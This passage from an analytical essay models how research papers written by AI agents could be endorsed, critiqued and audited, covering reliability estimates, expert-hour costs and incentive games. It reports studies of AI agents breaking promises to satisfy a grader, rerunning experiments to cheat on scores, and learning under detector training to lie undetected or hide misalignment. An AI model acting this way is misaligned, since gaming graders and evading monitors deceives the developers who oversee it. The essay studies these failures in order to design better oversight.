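| 4. Assigned critic | Objections, replies, rulings, hours spent | Anyone who can choose a gentle critic or put pressure on the adjudicator |
| 5. Revised endorsement | Final version, claims covered, what the endorser checked, a new forecast | A company that wants to deploy the model and presses the endorser to sign |
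| 6. Random audit | The draw, and the numbers of supported, misrepresented and uncertain claims | Anyone who can predict or repeat the draw, or an auditor who depends on the endorser for work |
| 7. Published score | Forecast scores, error rates for endorsed and refused papers, the auditor's estimated sensitivity | An organiser who leaves out unfinished audits |

The first score is the least informed judgement in the review, but comparing it with audit results helps show how reliable the endorser's first impressions are. If papers with high blinded scores fail audits as often as papers with low ones, those impressions probably reflect presentation more than correctness. The forecast from step 5 is a better guide to how far to trust a paper.

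A person who held two of these roles could corrupt several steps at once. For example, an endorser who also chose the auditor could forecast a 95% chance of passing and then pick someone lenient. SCORE kept such roles apart by having the Center for Open Science coordinate the sampling and replications while two independent teams collected the human forecasts. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* recommends separating forecasters from testers, selecting adjudicators independently, and offering rewards that don't depend on a particular result.

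### What an endorsement would be worth

In the invented example of 100 papers, 60 were correct, and the endorser approved 85% of the correct papers and 65% of the incorrect ones. If the combined review lowers those rates to 75% and 20%, the endorser approves 45 correct papers and 8 incorrect ones. An endorsed paper then has an 85% chance of being correct, up from 66%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.75.

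Nobody has measured these rates for a combined review. If the critic produced the whole improvement, the adjudicator would have to uphold fatal objections to 18 (69%) of the 26 incorrect papers that the endorser had passed, and to only 6 of the 51 correct ones. The best AI critics found about 70% of planted errors, but a critic may find a smaller share here because the endorser has already rejected the papers with the most obvious errors.

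The gain also shrinks if the critic and the auditor share a blind spot. Suppose some of those 26 incorrect papers contain a kind of error that neither can recognise, perhaps because both rely on the same language model. The critic still catches 69% of the rest, and the auditor recognises every other kind of error.

| Share of the 26 papers with an error in the blind spot | Incorrect papers endorsed | Chance that an endorsed paper is correct | The same chance, according to the audit |
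|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 85% | 85% |
| A quarter | 12.5 | 78% | 90% |
| Half | 17 | 73% | 94% |
| All | 26 | 63% | 100% |

As the blind spot grows, the endorsements get worse while the audit results get better. In the last row, readers would be better off with the endorser alone, because the critic removes six correct papers and no incorrect ones. Replacing only the auditor would still leave 17 incorrect papers in the third row. But the audit would give the true figure of 73%, and the organiser would know to look for a different critic.

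Such blind spots are a real possibility if AI systems fill both roles. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews resembled one another far more than human reviews did, both for the same paper and across papers. The AI ratings were also less informative about which papers a conference accepted. The study used a single prompt, so varied prompts might produce more varied reviews, and similar reviews don't prove that the reviewers miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could test this more directly, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI assistance. An organiser could give the same papers to the critic and the auditor separately and count the errors that both miss.

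### The cost in expert hours

The next table estimates the work for 100 papers, using invented but plausible times. Only the 77 papers that the endorser provisionally approves go on to the later steps. The auditor checks ten endorsed papers and five refused ones.

| Task | Hours per paper | Papers | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a blinded copy and list the claims | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Read blind, score and forecast | 7 | 100 | 700 |
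| Examine the artifacts | 3 | 77 | 231 |
| Search for errors as the critic | 16 | 77 | 1,232 |
| Reply to objections and rule on them | 3 | 77 | 231 |
| Audit | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Total | | | 2,894 |

An endorser who read each paper once for six hours would need 600 hours, so the combined review takes nearly five times as long. The extra 2,294 hours prevent 18 false endorsements, at about 127 hours each. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, preventing one false endorsement costs about $19,000. This could be a bargain if a decision to deploy a powerful model depends on the paper, but it is far too much for a routine result.

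The same researchers paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each AI research agent. Reviewing one paper in full would cost about $4,300, enough to run one agent continuously for 45 days, not counting the computers that run its experiments. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that producing a plausible paper used to take a lot of effort, which filtered out some unreliable work. AI has reduced the effort of producing a paper more than the effort of verifying one.

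Ma attributes much of the work of verifying papers to their being written in prose. To check whether a paper's claims are valid, a reader has to work out which evidence and assumptions each one depends on, and every later reader has to do it again. Ma proposes that authors record these connections once in a "blueprint", a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions that accompanies the paper. If a blueprint saved the endorser two hours per paper and the critic and auditor four each, the review would take about 570 fewer hours, a fifth of the total. Those savings are invented, and Ma's blueprint is still a proof-of-concept prototype. Everyone who relied on a blueprint might also overlook the same assumption if the author had left it out.

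Even with that saving, there could be more papers than the reviewers have time for. Ten experts who each gave 400 hours a year could put about 138 papers through the full review, or about 172 with blueprints. If agents wrote 1,000, the organiser would have to reserve the full review for the papers that matter most to a safety assessment.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

All these calculations assume that 60 of every 100 papers are correct, however people review them. In practice, what reviewers reward affects what authors submit, and those submissions in turn affect how reviewers work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models this as a game between a population of authors and a population of reviewers. Authors choose either acceptance-oriented research, which they design to please reviewers, or exploratory research, which may bring them less recognition. Reviewers either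 check the important claims or rely on superficial signs of merit. People and AI systems can make any of these choices, and the choices that bring greater rewards become more common.

In the main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work costs 0.2.

| | Accepted by careful reviewers | Net payoff | Accepted by superficial reviewers | Net payoff |
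|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |

In the model, exploratory work is the better choice for authors when all reviewers are careful, but acceptance-oriented work becomes better once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. The model assumes that acceptance-oriented authors add to reviewers' workload, so superficial reviewing becomes the better choice for reviewers once these authors are a majority.

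The community can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one with exploratory authors and careful reviewers and the other with acceptance-oriented authors and superficial reviewers. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both, so the number of publications would not reveal a difference in scientific value. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the value of an exploratory one, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second. If it has 1.2 times the value, the behavior of authors and reviewers would not change, but the second state would produce more value, 0.78 per submission.

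An organiser can move the community out of the second state by assigning careful reviews that decide the outcome of more than 75% of submissions, or by paying careful reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2. The support can be temporary. In a simulation that started with 80% of authors and reviewers following the worse practices, a bonus of 0.3 produced a lasting recovery if it continued for 43 units of model time, but not if it ended sooner. All these numbers are illustrative, and the time units don't correspond to months or years.

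Auditing one paper in five may still be useful despite the 75% threshold. The model assumes that authors lose nothing from a careful review except the chance of acceptance. If rejection by an auditor also carried a penalty equal to the value of acceptance, the threshold would fall to 50%. However, the penalty would also apply to the 35% of exploratory papers that careful reviewers reject.

The model's result on production speed may matter more for AI research. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers in the time one exploratory paper takes, they earn 0.70 while exploratory authors earn 0.45, even when every reviewer is careful, and the better state is no longer stable. AI agents could easily exceed that two-to-one ratio, so an organiser might need to limit submissions as well as improve reviews.

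### AI authors trained on endorsements

A developer who uses endorsements as a training reward can adapt an AI author much faster than human authors adapt to a conference. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such training makes a model side with its grader against its developers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

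With a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how often released models behave this way. But the gap grew between the two versions, and something similar could happen to agents trained on endorsements. An agent that aims for approval and one that aims for correctness can produce the same papers when endorsers judge correctly, so the developer may see no difference until the endorsers make a mistake.

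If the endorsers rely on AI reviewers, agents could also learn which kinds of presentation those reviewers reward. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that highlighting a paper's strengths worked better than rebutting criticisms, and that rebuttals could backfire. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that the rewrites that raised scores also made papers more alike.

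An agent could also resubmit the same paper until someone endorses it. Chen and colleagues caught their research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. If every submission went to a new endorser and critic whose mistakes were independent, three attempts would raise an incorrect paper's chance of endorsement from 20% to 49%. The chance that an endorsed paper is correct would fall from 85% to 75%. The organiser should therefore link all submissions of the same work and show each new endorser the earlier objections.

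### Whether to train on audit results

If agents make the same mistake in a hundred papers, it would be wasteful to correct each paper without also retraining the agents. Audit results seem a better training signal than endorsements because they track correctness more closely. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it answered correctly more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the model had no incentive to explain its answers convincingly. Agents trained on audits might similarly write papers that are more often correct but that endorsers are less willing to sign.

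The argument for withholding audit results from training is that agents may learn to pass the audit without becoming more reliable. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of the models that developers train are aligned. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developers discard every model that fails and train a new one from another randomly chosen idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train models to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training makes the misalignment undetectable rather than removing it.

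The same distinction applies to papers. Having to abandon a rejected paper and start a different project resembles the first process, while revising the paper until it passes is closer to the second. One commenter objected that the example treats alignment ideas as independent, when most of them may work or almost none may. Another argued that selection also changes which models survive, so neither method is pure.

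Experiments suggest that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or evasive, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector to flag suspicious answers. Simulated expert reviewers penalised the lies it flagged, while cheaper reviewers preferred the lies it missed to the truth. A model that tried out new answers during training could end up lying undetected more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training strongly penalised changes from its original behaviour. Training only on existing answers kept lies below 25% at realistic detection rates.

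Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that the approach worked better with larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. That trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high, given that the detector missed only 1% of lies before the model adapted. Detectors trained on a different dataset also raised many more false alarms. For one model family, the share of honest answers they flagged rose from 1.9% to at least 43%.

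Research auditors are unlikely to catch 99% of errors, so training on all their verdicts could teach agents which errors auditors miss. It seems safer to train on errors that can be checked by rerunning code or comparing files, such as a score that doesn't match the code, and to keep audits that rely on judgement out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a blog post about monitoring models' reasoning, likewise recommends dividing measures between training and evaluation, because a measure is much more useful for evaluation if developers haven't trained on it.

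Chen and colleagues split their evaluations three ways. Their agents optimised methods against one set of benchmarks, the researchers chose among the leading methods with a hidden benchmark, and they then tested the winners with a behavioural audit that played no part in the choice. The last stage matters even if nobody trains on the audits. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of an agent by auditing ten papers from each, and every version gets 15% of its papers wrong. There is a 99% chance that at least one version gets a perfect record by luck, so the developer needs new audits to find out how good the chosen version is.

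Splitting audits between training and estimation makes the estimates less precise. Thirty clean audits by a perfect auditor would put an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate, but if 20 of them go into training, the remaining ten raise that bound to about 26%. The organiser also can't keep an error secret while people rely on the paper. Once a correction is public, developers may train later agents on it, and those agents will need new audits.
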